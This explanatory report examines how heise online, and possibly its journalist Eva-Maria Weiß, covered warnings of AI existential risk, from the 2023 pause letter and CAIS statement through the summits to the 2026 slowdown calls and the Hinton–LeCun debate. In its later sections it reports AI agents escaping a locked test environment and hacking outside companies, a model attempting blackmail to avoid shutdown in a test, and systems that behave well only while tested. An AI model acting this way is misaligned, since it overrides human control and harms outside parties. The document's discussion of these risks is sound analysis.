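# Eva-Maria Weiß's reporting on AI risk for heise online

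## Eva-Maria Weiß, heise online and the question of existential risk

Eva-Maria Weiß is a journalist who writes about artificial intelligence (AI) for heise online, a German technology news site. Since 2023, reporters covering AI have had to deal with warnings from researchers and company heads that the technology they are building could wipe out humanity or escape human control. Danger on this scale is usually called existential risk, which means a risk of human extinction or of a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's future prospects.

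Little is known about how Weiß has covered those warnings. Searches found no articles under her byline on the pause letter of March 2023, which asked AI laboratories to stop training their most powerful systems for six months, on the warnings of the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton, or on the later open letter about superintelligence (AI that outperforms humans at virtually all intellectual tasks). They also found nothing by her on the CAIS statement of May 2023 or the AI summits that governments have held since that November, though the searches did not try those two by name. The reason may well be that the search index is incomplete, since the same searches found no heise articles by anyone else either. No source has confirmed her job title, or whether she writes commentary, conducts interviews or presents podcasts as well as reporting news.

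What remains open to description is the place she writes for, and the idea that the warnings turn on.

### heise online and its podcast

Heise online belongs to Heise Medien, part of a family-owned group in Hanover. Heinz Heise founded the publishing house in 1949, and its first product was an address book for the town of Bünde. Directories are still a core business, alongside computing magazines such as *c't*. In its advertising data, heise online promises news seven days a week on the IT industry and its "scientific and political environment". That remit is broad enough to cover an open letter or a meeting of ministers.

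The audience figures that heise advertises come from a survey of decision-makers in German business and government. For 2026 they show 31,000 more such readers than before, a rise of 20 per cent, which implies a total of about 186,000. These readers approve software purchases but may not be able to program. The figures therefore don't show whether heise's readers are technically trained, though its subjects suggest they are and people tend to think so. Even a system administrator who is familiar with language models may not know the extinction argument, which draws more on philosophy than on IT.

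Some of heise's customers also pay for advice on using AI. The Decoder's *heise KI PRO*, a subscription for companies, includes 12 long articles on AI in business, each with a webinar, and 24 newsletters. The heise brand therefore serves an audience with a practical stake in the technology that the warnings are about, though nothing suggests that this influences the news coverage.

The Decoder, a German news site devoted to AI, is also heise's partner on the podcast *KI-Update*. The podcast began as a daily. When Basic Thinking's *„KI-Update“ von heise* (2025) recommended it in March 2025, short news editions ran from Monday to Thursday, and a longer "deep dive" of 20 minutes to an hour followed on Friday. The deep dive of 28 February 2025 covered an AI system that Frankfurt airport was introducing to speed up aircraft handling. By January 2026, the Audible listing for Isabel Grünewald's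 *KI-Update* described three updates a week, with experts on Fridays. The listing credits only Grünewald, which leaves open whether Weiß has ever worked on the podcast.

The podcast covers extinction warnings. The title of heise online's *KI-Update kompakt* (2026) for 16 September lists "KI-Warnungen" (AI warnings) first, ahead of Microsoft, Apple and the development of drones. Their place at the top could suggest prominence, but sharing an episode with three ordinary technology stories could equally suggest that they are routine news. Deciding between these readings, or judging the framing (what a report puts first, whom it quotes, which words it uses, what context it adds), would require listening to the episode.

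### News, commentary and the author's name

A day earlier, heise had published a quite different article on the same subject. In *Ach, die besorgten „KI“-Bros* (roughly "Oh, those worried 'AI' bros"), tante (2026) argued that the warnings were nothing new and that the industry had other interests. Heise clearly labelled the article as opinion. The headline begins with "Kommentar", the article is in the site's opinion section, and the summary names the writer and uses the verb "kommentiert". The quotation marks around "KI", the German abbreviation for AI, also convey an attitude that a news report would normally avoid.

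The next day's podcast episode is in the news section, and heise's post about it on the social network Mastodon names no author. Both posts carry the hashtag "#news", so only the "#Kommentar" tag on tante's distinguishes them. The missing name is a bigger problem for anyone tracing a single journalist's work, because a news post on Mastodon shows that heise covered a story but not whether a staff member, a news agency or an outside contributor wrote it. Outsiders do write for the site. The University of Bamberg's publication records list *Künstliche Intelligenz überholt das Daily*, by Hopf, Glaser and Dorsch (2025), as a heise online article.

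If a signed news report by Weiß surfaced under a headline such as "Hinton warns of extinction", it would show that Hinton had given that warning and that heise thought its readers should know, but not that Weiß agreed. News reporters attribute claims to the people who make them, and a reporter who thought the claim absurd would write much the same sentence. The selection of quotes and the order of paragraphs would be better evidence of her view, though still weak, since an editor may have cut a sceptic quoted in the last paragraph or rewritten the headline.

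Interviews and podcasts need the same care, because an interviewer may raise an objection she does not hold to get a good answer, and a podcast presenter may be reading a colleague's script. Commentary does express the writer's own views, but only that writer's. Tante's impatience with the warnings should therefore not be attributed to heise's newsroom, let alone to Weiß.

### What counts as an existential risk

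The philosopher Nick Bostrom introduced the term in 2002, and his definition already covered both extinction and the permanent ruin of humanity's potential. A thought experiment that Derek Parfit published in 1984 shows why someone might want a separate term for this. He asked readers to compare peace, a nuclear war that kills 99 per cent of people, and a war that kills everyone. He supposed that most people would see the bigger difference between peace and the first war. Parfit saw it between the two wars, because the survivors of the first could rebuild and might have a very long history ahead of them. On this view, the loss from extinction includes humanity's future as well as the people killed.

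Reports on AI often fail to separate existential risk from present harms, sometimes because the people they report on do the same. Digital Trends' *AI researchers warn of ‘human extinction’ threat without further oversight* covers a letter in which current and former employees of AI companies listed deeper inequality, disinformation, and a loss of control over AI systems that could end in human extinction. Only the last is existential. Inequality and disinformation are present harms, as are biased decisions and lost jobs. They affect identifiable people, and laws or better systems can at least in principle remedy them. Critics of the CAIS statement wanted attention on harms of this kind. According to Popular Science's *Big Tech’s latest AI doomsday warning might be more of the same*, they listed algorithmic harm, exploited labour, stolen data and the use of resources that worsens the climate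 crisis.

A harm classed as present can still be large. The definition sorts dangers by whether humanity could recover, not by how likely they are or which deserve money and attention first. German coverage in September 2026 included a dispute about each of these other questions. On likelihood, Deutschlandfunk's *Forscher warnen vor Super-KI* (2026) contrasted developers who warn of extinction with experts who find the warnings exaggerated. On priority, Stuttgarter Zeitung's *Weltuntergang durch KI* discussed whether doomsday scenarios distract from the real dangers. The two questions are separate, since a person could think extinction quite possible and still want regulators to start with disinformation.

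Blurring the line between extinction and catastrophe also makes risk estimates hard to interpret. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) said that leading researchers calculate the risk of human extinction, but gave their figures, "10%, 20%, sometimes far higher", as the odds of an AI "catastrophe". Those may be different quantities. If catastrophe includes a disaster that kills many millions but from which the survivors recover, a 20 per cent chance of catastrophe is compatible with a much lower chance of extinction. Another article from the same day, Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026), spoke of a "non-zero chance" that AI kills off humanity within a decade, a phrase that would cover even a one-in-a-million chance.

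If a criminal group used an AI model to find flaws in the software that controls a country's power grid, and cut off the electricity for three weeks in January, hospitals would run out of generator fuel, water pumps would stop, and thousands of people would die. This would be a catastrophe but not an existential one, because neighbouring countries would still have power and could send engineers, and the country would eventually repair its grid and recover. A larger attack would be existential only if it made recovery impossible. If the blackout set off a nuclear war that nobody survived, the attack would have been one step towards an existential catastrophe, and the argument would mostly be about how likely the later steps were.

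In the second case, AI systems come to run most companies, power stations and weapons, and people can no longer correct them or switch them off. Even if nobody has died, this could be an existential catastrophe under the second half of the definition. That depends on whether the loss of control is permanent and on what humanity has lost, both of which are hard to establish. If engineers regain control after a month, the episode was a frightening incident rather than an existential catastrophe, but on the first day nobody may be able to tell which it is. Some might also argue that people could live well under machines they do not control if the machines treated them kindly, while others would answer that a species that can no longer decide its own future has lost most of that future. Extinction raises neither question, which may be why it gets the headlines. *Does AI pose an existential risk?*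 (Snoswell, Shafiabady and colleagues, 2025), written for a general audience, was introduced with the claim that superintelligent AI "will kill us all".

German reports call the second case "Kontrollverlust" (loss of control), a term that covers anything from a program ignoring an instruction to the end of human self-government. The Stuttgarter Zeitung wrote of "total" loss of control. "Total" describes how much control people would lose, but the definition of existential risk also depends on whether they could regain it.

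## Open letters and summit declarations

Between March 2023 and September 2026, researchers, company heads and governments signed several short texts about the dangers of advanced AI. No article by Weiß about these texts is known, so only heise's coverage can be checked against them. Two of the heise articles carry another journalist's initials, and the rest have no known author.

### The pause letter

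The Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit concerned with large-scale technological risks, published the pause letter in late March 2023, two weeks after OpenAI released GPT-4. The letter called on all AI laboratories to immediately stop training systems "more powerful than GPT-4" for at least six months, publicly and verifiably. Other work on AI could continue. If the laboratories did not agree quickly, the letter called for governments to impose a moratorium.

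The Decoder's *Musk, Wozniak, Bengio* highlighted four signatories: Elon Musk, Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak, Turing Award winner Yoshua Bengio and Emad Mostaque, co-founder of the image-generation company Stability AI. Mostaque gave up little by signing, since Stability AI had no language model near GPT-4's level. Musk was setting up his own AI company, xAI, which he announced that July.

The letter's threshold, "more powerful than GPT-4", was hard to apply because OpenAI had disclosed neither the model's size nor the amount of computation used to train it. A rival laboratory could not know during training whether it was over the threshold. It could compare its finished model with GPT-4, but by then the training that the letter was meant to prevent would be over. Lawmakers later based thresholds on the amount of computation used in training, which developers can estimate in advance. A US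 executive order of October 2023 required reports on models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, and the EU's AI Act presumes a "systemic risk" above 10^25.

The letter said just as little about enforcement. It called for a verifiable pause but did not say who would verify it. The laboratories were also supposed to spend the six months agreeing on safety protocols with independent outside experts, but the letter did not name any, as Popular Science's *There’s a glaring issue with the AI moratorium letter* noted. The institute filled some of these gaps in April with a policy paper that proposed outside audits and controls on access to computing power.

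No leading laboratory paused. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, said in April that the letter lacked technical nuance. He also said that OpenAI was not training GPT-5, although an early version of the letter had claimed it was.

Heise online returned to the letter in 2026, when the AI company Anthropic warned of AI that develops itself. *Skynet scenario*, a heise article whose author is unknown, fairly described the letter as an earlier demand that had fizzled out. It also called the proposed pause "mandatory", which is only partly right, because the letter proposed compulsion as a fallback. The word may come from the translation, since heise publishes English versions of its German articles. The article's phrase "serious consequences" for humanity is milder than the letter, which asked whether people should risk losing control of their civilisation. The letter also asked about propaganda and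 lost jobs, so signing it does not show a fear of extinction.

### The CAIS statement

On 30 May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit in San Francisco, published a 22-word sentence about the danger of extinction through AI. It calls on the world to treat this danger as "a global priority" alongside other threats to whole societies, such as pandemics and nuclear war.

The pause letter calls for an action, while the CAIS statement ranks a risk, so it is possible to agree with only one of them. Someone could accept the ranking but oppose a pause because less careful developers would use the time to catch up, or want a pause because of disinformation while considering extinction far-fetched. The signatures reflect this difference. Altman and Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, signed the statement but not the letter, while Bengio and Mostaque signed both. The Center for AI Safety's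 *Statement on AI Risk* also lists as signatories the OpenAI co-founders John Schulman and Wojciech Zaremba, and Mustafa Suleyman, who was then running the start-up Inflection AI.

The organisers themselves blurred what the signatories had agreed to. The headline of the Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023), "Risk of Extinction from AI on Scale with Nuclear War", makes a claim about the size of the risk that is not in the sentence people signed. A signatory could think extinction through AI much less likely than nuclear war and still want governments to give it similar attention, because extinction would be so much worse. A journalist who worked from the press release would have reported a stronger claim than the one people had signed.

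The sentence deliberately leaves out how AI would cause extinction. DW's *Top AI executives warn of 'risk of extinction'* (2023) reported that, according to the statement's preamble, people find it hard to voice concerns about AI's most severe risks, and a succinct text might open up discussion. The centre's director, Dan Hendrycks, separately sent CBS MoneyWatch a list of "numerous pathways" to extinction that included bioweapons deadlier than natural pandemics, according to Bova in *Read This Terrifying One-Sentence Statement About AI's Threat to Humanity*.

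Leaving out the mechanisms made it easier to collect signatures, but it also made the statement a poor guide to policy, because a government could agree with all of it and still not know which law to pass first. A biologist who fears engineered viruses and a computer scientist who fears a system that resists being switched off can both sign it, though the biologist may want controls on companies that sell synthetic DNA and the computer scientist may want limits on training.

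### Why company heads might sign

Critics attributed the company signatures to self-interest. In their view, warning that a product could end the world also advertises its power. It may also bring favourable regulation, because licences and compulsory tests burden a start-up more than OpenAI. Two weeks before the statement appeared, Altman had told a US Senate hearing that the government should license the most capable models. That autumn, the academic Peta Masters raised a similar concern in King's College London's *King's researchers comment on the outcomes of the UK AI Safety Summit* (2023), that it suits the leading developers to "mystify non-specialists" and to overclaim.

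Hendrycks answered the statement's critics by saying that societies can manage several risks at once, so work on extinction need not displace work on bias or disinformation. This is a reasonable answer to people who want present harms to come first. It doesn't address motive, since a company could be using the extinction warning for its own ends whether or not society can manage several risks at once.

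The list of signatories is a better answer to the objection about motive, since many were academics with no AI product to sell and Geoffrey Hinton had just left Google. The objection explains at most the company signatures. It also doesn't show that the warning is false, because people can profit from a true warning. It does justify treating an executive's signature as weaker evidence than a professor's, and reading closely any proposal for regulation that comes with it. Critics can cite a June 2023 report in *Time* that OpenAI had lobbied to water down the EU's AI Act while its chief executive was publicly calling for regulation.

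### The summits, from Bletchley to New Delhi

Just over a week after the CAIS statement, the British government announced that it would host an international meeting on AI safety, which took place at Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November 2023. In the Bletchley Declaration, 28 countries, including the United States and China, and the European Union recognised a potential for "serious, even catastrophic, harm" from the most capable models. The text does not mention extinction, so a government could sign it without taking a side on existential risk. The declaration was not binding, but the signatories agreed to identify risks together and to develop their own policies.

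The argument about extinction took place around the declaration. DW's headline *Doomers and tech bosses at odds at Bletchley Park summit* (2023) was typical of the time in presenting the two groups as opposing camps. "Doomer" is an informal and often dismissive label for someone who thinks AI is likely to cause a catastrophe for humanity. The division is too neat, because several of the best-known tech bosses had signed the extinction statement five months earlier.

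The practical results of Bletchley were AI safety institutes in Britain and the United States and an international scientific report on the risks, led by Bengio. At the next summit, in Seoul on 21 and 22 May 2024, 16 companies went further than any government had. They promised to define thresholds at which a model's risks would become intolerable, and not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below them. This was the closest any of the summits came to the pause letter, but the promise was voluntary and each company would set its own thresholds. The companies were due to publish their plans before the next summit, and not all did.

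That summit, held in Paris on 10 and 11 February 2025, had a different purpose. The French hosts dropped "safety" from the title and called it the AI Action Summit. According to CSIS's *France’s AI Action Summit*, "action" meant AI adoption. *Paris AI summit signals pivot from safety to adoption*, by the law firm Pinsent Masons, told businesses to expect commercial opportunities. *AI Action Summit in Paris*, by the campaign group AlgorithmWatch, complained of a "firework" of initiatives based on the idea that Europe needs more AI, bigger data centres and lighter regulation.

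Only two heise articles on the summits have surfaced, both about Paris. Both end with the initials "mki", which are not Weiß's. The earlier one, heise online's *AI summit in Paris*, previews the meeting under the subtitle "between the arms race and betting on the future". It reported that observers thought the risks of AI had moved into the background while people preferred to talk about opportunities in medicine and climate research. It added that the summit was avoiding the question of what rules humanity might need before AI matches or surpasses people, which company heads expected within five years.

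The heise article emphasizes much the same topics as the summit it describes, which was more or less an economic summit. It opens with energy use and Europe's place in the AI race, then moves on to President Emmanuel Macron's plan to invest 109 billion euros and American complaints about European regulation. The remark about risk, attributed to unnamed observers, comes at the end of the sixth paragraph.

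The final declaration made news mainly because the United States and Britain refused to sign it. Heise online's second article headed *AI summit in Paris* reported the refusal on the Tuesday afternoon, before the exact wording was public, relying on other media and a leak. Sixty countries had signed, including China and India. Heise cited a Politico report that the United States objected to individual phrases about sustainable and inclusive AI. The British government had given no reason beyond national interests, though some reports suggested that it saw little point in a declaration without the United States.

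Britain soon gave more detail, citing national security and a lack of clarity about global governance, according to Tech Monitor. If so, Britain and the US refused to sign for nearly opposite reasons. The US vice-president, JD Vance, had used his speech to attack Europe's "excessive regulation", as quoted in Irish Examiner's *US and UK refuse to sign Paris summit declaration on 'inclusive' AI*, whereas Britain complained that the text did too little on security. Britain's stated reason may still have been a pretext for staying close to Washington, but three days later Britain renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute, which at least fits that reason.

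Like the leak, the published text emphasizes inclusion. The version on the Canadian Prime Minister's website opens with the public interest, digital divides and the United Nations' development goals. Heise's report on the refusal describes the quarrel accurately and covers Vance's criticism of EU law and of China at length. It does not mention that the summit series began fifteen months earlier with a meeting about catastrophic risk. Without that context, a reader might see the Paris summit as a trade dispute between the United States and the EU, and miss that the original subject was largely absent.

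India hosted the next meeting, the AI Impact Summit, in New Delhi in February 2026. Its organisers arranged the programme around "people, planet and progress". In a little over two years, the summit's title had changed from safety to action to impact, and its central question had changed from which models might be too dangerous to who would benefit from them. There are decent reasons for this, since most of the countries in New Delhi have no frontier laboratory to regulate, and access to AI is a more immediate problem for them than losing control of it. But the change left people who worried about extinction without a meeting of governments devoted to their concern.

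### The call to prohibit superintelligence

In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute again collected signatures, this time on a call to prohibit the development of superintelligence until there is broad scientific consensus that it can be done safely and controllably, and strong public support. According to the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter 65*, more than 50,000 people signed. They included Bengio, Hinton and Wozniak, who had signed or been close to earlier campaigns. CBS News also found surprising names, especially Steve Bannon and Glenn Beck, whom the organisers had recruited to reach supporters of President Trump. The heads of the leading AI companies did not sign.

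The pause letter set a limit of six months, whereas this statement calls for a prohibition that depends on scientific consensus and strong public support. The prohibition could last for decades, or for ever if a stubborn minority of researchers held out. The statement does not specify who would measure the consensus or how much public support counts as strong. It also sets no technical threshold. Laboratories train successive general models, each somewhat better than the last, rather than a system labelled "superintelligence", so a company could maintain at every step that its latest model did not yet qualify.

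Signatories disagreed on whether they were asking for a ban. The Decoder's *The AI pause group is back with another warning about superintelligence* quoted the computer scientist Stuart Russell, who said the text was not "a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense" but a proposal to require adequate safety measures. His reading makes sense if the text is mainly about the conditions it sets, since regulators also keep a new drug off the market until its maker has shown that it is safe. But the text uses the word "prohibition", so a journalist could have accurately quoted it in a headline.

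No heise report on the statement from that month has been found. The closest match, from a year later, is heise online's *Warum ControlAI ein Verbot von Superintelligenz fordert* (2026), which announced a podcast episode on ControlAI, a campaign group that also wants a ban. The post describes superintelligence as surpassing humans "in allen Bereichen" (in all areas) and attributes both the warning and the demand to the group. It names no author or presenter. The episode was one of heise's long Friday episodes, which suggests that by October 2026 its editors thought a ban was worth explaining at length, though not that they favoured one.

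### The slowdown call of September 2026

Meanwhile, the companies themselves had begun to ask for restraint. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) traced the change to three disclosures. In April, Anthropic revealed that its unreleased model Claude Mythos had learned to find and exploit security flaws that had gone unnoticed for nearly two decades. In June, it called for a globally coordinated way to pause development and disclosed that Claude was writing more than 80 per cent of its code. In July, OpenAI admitted that its AI agents had escaped from a locked test environment, reached the internet and hacked at least two outside companies. That month, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies signed the open letter *Pacing the Frontier*, which asked the US government to support tools for slowing automated AI development. In early September, a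 resignation post by Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon set off what Axios called an online panic.

Days later Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for slower development, and Altman, Hassabis and Musk backed him. Heise online's Mastodon post of 13 September, *Anthropic, OpenAI & Co. fordern Pause bei KI-Modellen* (2026), linked the call to recent hacking incidents and to growing worry about AI getting out of control. Its headline says the companies are demanding a "Pause", but the sentence underneath says only that they favour "weniger Tempo" (less speed). The sentence is more accurate, because Amodei opposes a general pause. A reader who remembered the 2023 pause letter would have taken the headline to mean that the companies had finally accepted it.

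It is not known who wrote the article behind the post. Weiß may have written it, but an editor on weekend duty could easily have adapted a report from the news agency dpa. The dpa report was out before five that Sunday morning and appeared in the Ostfriesen-Zeitung as *Amerikanische KI-Bosse für verlangsamte Entwicklung*. Heise posted its own article at about half past eleven. The timing doesn't prove that heise adapted the dpa report, and the two summaries differ in wording, with dpa mentioning one recent incident and heise several. The agency's headline used "verlangsamte Entwicklung" (slower development), which avoids the confusion with a pause.

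Eleven days later another dpa report, *Experten fordern Kurswechsel von KI-Konzernen* in the Ostfriesen-Zeitung, described OpenAI and Anthropic as slowing their development and asked whether this was enough. The distinction between calling for a slowdown and carrying one out is important here. The report also said that Daniela Gerd tom Markotten, who heads Germany's Hasso Plattner Institute, wanted the companies to open up their closed systems.

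The old suspicion about motives returned at once. Weizenbaum-Institut's *Was steckt hinter dem Ruf nach einer Verlangsamung der KI-Entwicklung?*, an interview with the market researcher Sebastian Koth, begins with the question of why companies would demand rules that might restrict them. One possible answer is that a slowdown protects whoever is already ahead. Another is the prisoner's dilemma in the Axios headline. Suppose that every laboratory would rather see all of them slow down than all of them race, but that each does best if it races while the others hold back. Then none will slow down alone, and even a sincere company will ask the government to bind everyone. A cynical company would ask for the same thing, so we can't tell from the call alone whether a company is sincere. The details of the proposed rules are better evidence.

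In November, Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* proposed compulsory risk assessments, outside testing and government power to block risky training. It also proposed a wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a much stronger model helps to build its successor. The wait would be at most half as long as the pause proposed in 2023, but it would recur with each such model, and the government could enforce it. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called the plan "regulatory capture".

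## Hinton, other warners and their sceptics

The letters and declarations call for pauses, priorities and bans, but none explains step by step why AI might end human civilisation. The argument behind them rests on four premises, and sceptics who sound alike often reject different premises.

### The argument in four premises

The argument starts from the premises that AI will surpass humans at virtually all intellectual tasks and that such a system's goals may diverge from ours. Developers train a model by rewarding some outputs and not others, rather than programming its goals directly. It may therefore learn to do whatever earns the reward instead of what they wanted, much as a pupil may learn to pass the exam without learning the subject. Humans may then fail to control the system, because one that outthinks its overseers can foresee how they will try to correct it. The last premise is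 that losing control would be irreversible. Engineers usually learn from accidents, but this one might leave no survivors, or none with the power to change anything.

A diverging goal need not be malicious. Stuart Russell uses the example of a robot whose only task is to fetch coffee. It can't fetch coffee if someone switches it off, so it has a reason to stop them, even though nobody gave it a wish to survive. Money, computing power and access to other machines would also help with almost any goal.

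All four premises have to hold, so people who agree on most of the argument can reach very different estimates of the risk. If someone thinks it 80 per cent likely that AI will surpass humans, and gives each later premise an even chance if the earlier ones hold, the risk comes to 0.8 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5, or 10 per cent. Someone who differs only in giving the first premise 10 per cent arrives at just over 1 per cent. News reports seldom go into this, and the conclusion is short enough to repeat in a headline or one sentence of a speech. Bareis, Ackerl and Heil (2026) noted in *AI going rogue?*, a review of the tacit assumptions behind such arguments, that Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, had echoed the CAIS statement in a speech to the European Parliament.

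### Hinton since 2023

Hinton spent decades developing the neural networks that underlie today's models. He left Google in early May 2023, at 75. Brown reported in *Why neural net pioneer Geoffrey Hinton is sounding the alarm on AI* that Hinton gave his age as one reason and a change of mind about digital intelligence as another. He had long assumed that computers would improve by becoming more like brains. By 2023 he suspected that they already had one large advantage over brains: thousands of copies of a model can each learn something different and share it at once, whereas people teach one another slowly through language.

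Hinton did not leave Google to attack it. According to The Decoder (2023), he said that the company had acted as responsibly as it could under capitalism, but that it ultimately answered to its shareholders. He had no specific solution, and he was pessimistic because he knew of no case in which less intelligent things controlled more intelligent ones.

At a conference in Las Vegas in August 2025, Hinton gave an example of a less intelligent being directing a far more intelligent one. A crying baby can direct its mother's behaviour because evolution has given mothers an instinct to care. Rogelberg (2025), in *‘Godfather of AI’ says tech companies should imbue AI models*, presented Hinton's "maternal instincts" as a counterweight to AI's goal to "get more control". Hinton proposed shaping AI's goals on the assumption that attempts to control it would probably fail. People would not need to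 restrain a superintelligence that cared about them, but he admitted that he did not know how to build one. Boran (2026), in *AI’s ‘maternal instinct’ reveals a narrow view of gender roles*, objected that he was relying on a dated view of motherhood, and wanted governance and accountability instead. Those are reasonable demands to make of AI companies, but they do less to address the case Hinton was worried about, in which nobody can hold the system to account any more.

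His estimates of the risk are lower than his reputation might suggest. In July 2025 he put the chance of catastrophic harm to humanity within 20 years at 20 per cent, according to Digital Watch's *Are we creating alien beings?* (2025). In September 2026 *KI außer Kontrolle?*, on the German site news.de, gave his figure as 10 per cent for extinction within a decade. He may not have changed his mind, since a constant risk of 10 per cent per decade adds up to 19 per cent over two decades, and "catastrophic harm" is broader than extinction.

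Humanity probably survives on either figure, so the label "doomer" doesn't really fit Hinton. It fits Eliezer Yudkowsky much better, because he expects more or less everyone to die if anyone builds superintelligence with present methods. Critics who use the word for both men can argue against Yudkowsky's near-certainty without addressing Hinton's 10 per cent.

By the autumn of 2026 Hinton was mostly talking about regulation. Huxiu's *Hinton最新访谈* (2026) summarises in Chinese his 6 October interview with the podcaster Nayeema Raza. He said that AI would not stop and that people should not refuse to use it. He wanted developers to prove that a frontier model was safe before releasing it, as drug companies must with new medicines, and thought there might be only one or two years left to prepare. He also said he had discussed a 30-year-old idea of his own with GPT, which designed and ran the experiments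 in minutes instead of a week.

*'We're creating alien beings'* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Hinton joined 400 scientists later that month in calling for a global body to contain AI. He was also responding to Jensen Huang, head of the chipmaker Nvidia, who had attacked his predictions. Huang has a commercial interest, since AI companies train their models on Nvidia's chips, but Hinton has certainly made bad predictions. In 2016 he said that people should stop training radiologists because AI would outperform them within five years, or perhaps ten. That is a good reason to distrust his timelines, but it has less bearing on whether anyone could control a superintelligence once it existed.

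Forbes Australia reported that Hinton said at the Hinton Lectures in Toronto in November that superintelligence was closer than expected and that we do not know how to keep it under control. The *Guardian* had published another interview with him on 3 November. Sina's *“AI教父”最新警告* (2026), a Chinese article about that interview, took its headline from a different fear, that AI could tear society apart. Hinton has warned of both kinds of danger from the start. In May 2023 he was worried that authoritarian governments would use AI to manipulate elections, so a reporter can quote him accurately on AI's dangers without mentioning extinction.

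### What the sceptics reject

Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award with Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, doubts that current methods lead to superintelligence. When the *Wall Street Journal* asked him whether AI would become smart enough to threaten humanity, he called the idea "complete B.S.", as TechSpot reported. He says that a system needs a world model to plan, meaning an internal model that predicts the state of the world after the system acts. Large language models learn to predict text, which LeCun thinks contains too little about the physical world to provide such a model. He thinks a machine would have to learn from video, audio and other noisy data. In a talk that Brown University (2026) reported in April, he treated the language-model approach as essentially a dead end on which investors had staked hundreds of billions of dollars.

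The warners can answer that their first premise, that AI will surpass humans by some method, doesn't depend on language models. LeCun is himself trying to find such a method, and if his approach works, his objection no longer applies. LeCun and Manyika's *Learning Abstractions* (2026) lists him as executive chairman of Advanced Machine Intelligence (AMI) Labs. That position gives him a commercial reason to call his competitors' approach a dead end, so people who discount Sam Altman's warnings because of OpenAI's interests should discount LeCun's reassurance a little too.

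Results from 2026 have badly weakened the capability objection that models only reproduce what people have trained them to do. In September OpenAI published a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous open question about the equations of fluid flow. About 10,000 AI agents found it in 88 hours, according to Live Science, and they had no published solution to copy. The claim that language models can't carry out long tasks has also become harder to defend. In November the evaluator METR reported that public models could complete tasks with checkable answers that take skilled people up to 27 hours, with a success rate of about 50%.

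LeCun's point about the physical world has held up better. A computer can check a proof or run a program, so developers can train a model on millions of attempts and have each one checked automatically. Nobody can check in the same way whether a robot has tidied a kitchen sensibly. But a system with less physical skill than a cat could still do a great deal of damage through a network. The AI agents that escaped from OpenAI's test environment in July 2026 and hacked outside companies needed no physical skill to do so.

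Other sceptics, again including LeCun, accept that AI may surpass us but deny that we would lose control of it. In 2019 he and the neuroscientist Anthony Zador argued in *Scientific American* that intelligence does not bring a drive to dominate. Humans have that drive, they wrote, because we evolved as social animals, and engineers don't need to build it into machines. The usual reply is Russell's coffee robot, which resists being switched off without wanting to dominate anyone.

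There is also a more practical case for optimism about control. Companies release systems that are each somewhat more capable than the last, and small failures show them what to fix before a large one happens. Aviation became safe in roughly this way. The escape in July fits this pattern, because OpenAI found out and could respond, but it also fits the warners' account, because the agents got out of an environment their developers had locked. Hinton argued in 2025 that language models were already showing worrying behaviour, such as trying to blackmail engineers to avoid a shutdown. Anthropic had seen this in a test it had designed to leave its model few other options, so the result shows what a model can do under pressure but is little guide to how often it would happen in ordinary use. The main disagreement is over whether the warning signs will continue. A system that can tell when it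 is being tested might behave well until it no longer has to, and the companies would then have no small failures to learn from.

A third group objects to the attention given to existential risk. Hagendorff (2023) argued in *KI-Alarmismus zwischen Spekulation und Selbstüberhöhung* that this risk had come to the foreground without objective grounds. The Friedrich Naumann Foundation, which is close to Germany's liberal FDP, called the arrival of human-level AI purely speculative and complained that nobody was asking about monopolies and political order. Governments have limited staff and parliamentary time, and time spent on machines that may never exist can't be spent on existing problems such as biased hiring systems.

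This argument was stronger when superintelligence seemed decades away. If Hinton is right that one or two years remain, the risk is no longer distant, and the critics need to dispute his date as well as his priorities. Some measures would also serve both sides. Rhein-Zeitung's *Warnungen vor KI-Gefahren* (2026) asked whether the alarm was exaggerated and reported a proposal by Daniela Gerd tom Markotten of the Hasso Plattner Institute for a body to audit the big American companies. Auditors with access to a model could check it for both bias and dangerous abilities, though research money is harder to share between the two concerns.

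### An article signed "emw"

Of the known articles on this dispute, only one may be by Weiß. heise's *Meta's head of AI* ends with the initials "emw", which match her name, but no source confirms that they are hers. It dates from around the Paris summit of February 2025 and reports on a talk by LeCun, then at Meta, to invited guests at an anniversary of the company's research laboratory in Paris. Even if Weiß did not write it, it is a useful example of how heise covered a leading sceptic.

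The article opens with LeCun's dislike of the term AGI (artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that matches humans across the board) and his view that anyone who expects it soon is wrong or has a very personal idea of what it means. The article doesn't name anyone who does expect it soon or give their arguments. Heise's preview of the summit had reported that company heads expected AGI within five years, so a reader of both articles would have seen both positions, but neither article presents them together.

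The article does explain the reasons for his doubts. LeCun gives the example of someone who sees half of a room and might guess from the light where the windows are, but can't predict what the other half looks like. He infers that a system built to generate predictions won't acquire knowledge of the world. He adds that a 17-year-old learns to drive in a few hours, while there are still no cars that can drive themselves everywhere. This is his objection to the first premise, in language that a reader with no training in machine learning can follow. However, the article never connects it with existential risk. It doesn't mention extinction or loss of control, or use "doomer" or any similar label. It mentions that LeCun had just received the Queen Elizabeth Prize, but not that he shared it with Hinton and Bengio, who think he is wrong about the danger. An article on the future of generative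 AI can reasonably leave that out, but a reader could finish it without learning that the argument has anything to do with human survival.

The article is unusually open about commercial interests. Its first paragraph calls OpenAI a competitor of Meta, so readers know that LeCun is talking about a rival. A notice at the end discloses that Meta invited the author and paid for the journey, with no conditions on the reporting. The author is also ironic in places. "Someone from Meta is warning against the Silicon Valley mindset" sounds sceptical, since Meta is itself a Silicon Valley company. When LeCun insists that nobody can yet build a robot as smart as a cat, the author notes that LeCun's team is working on it, starting with a dog.

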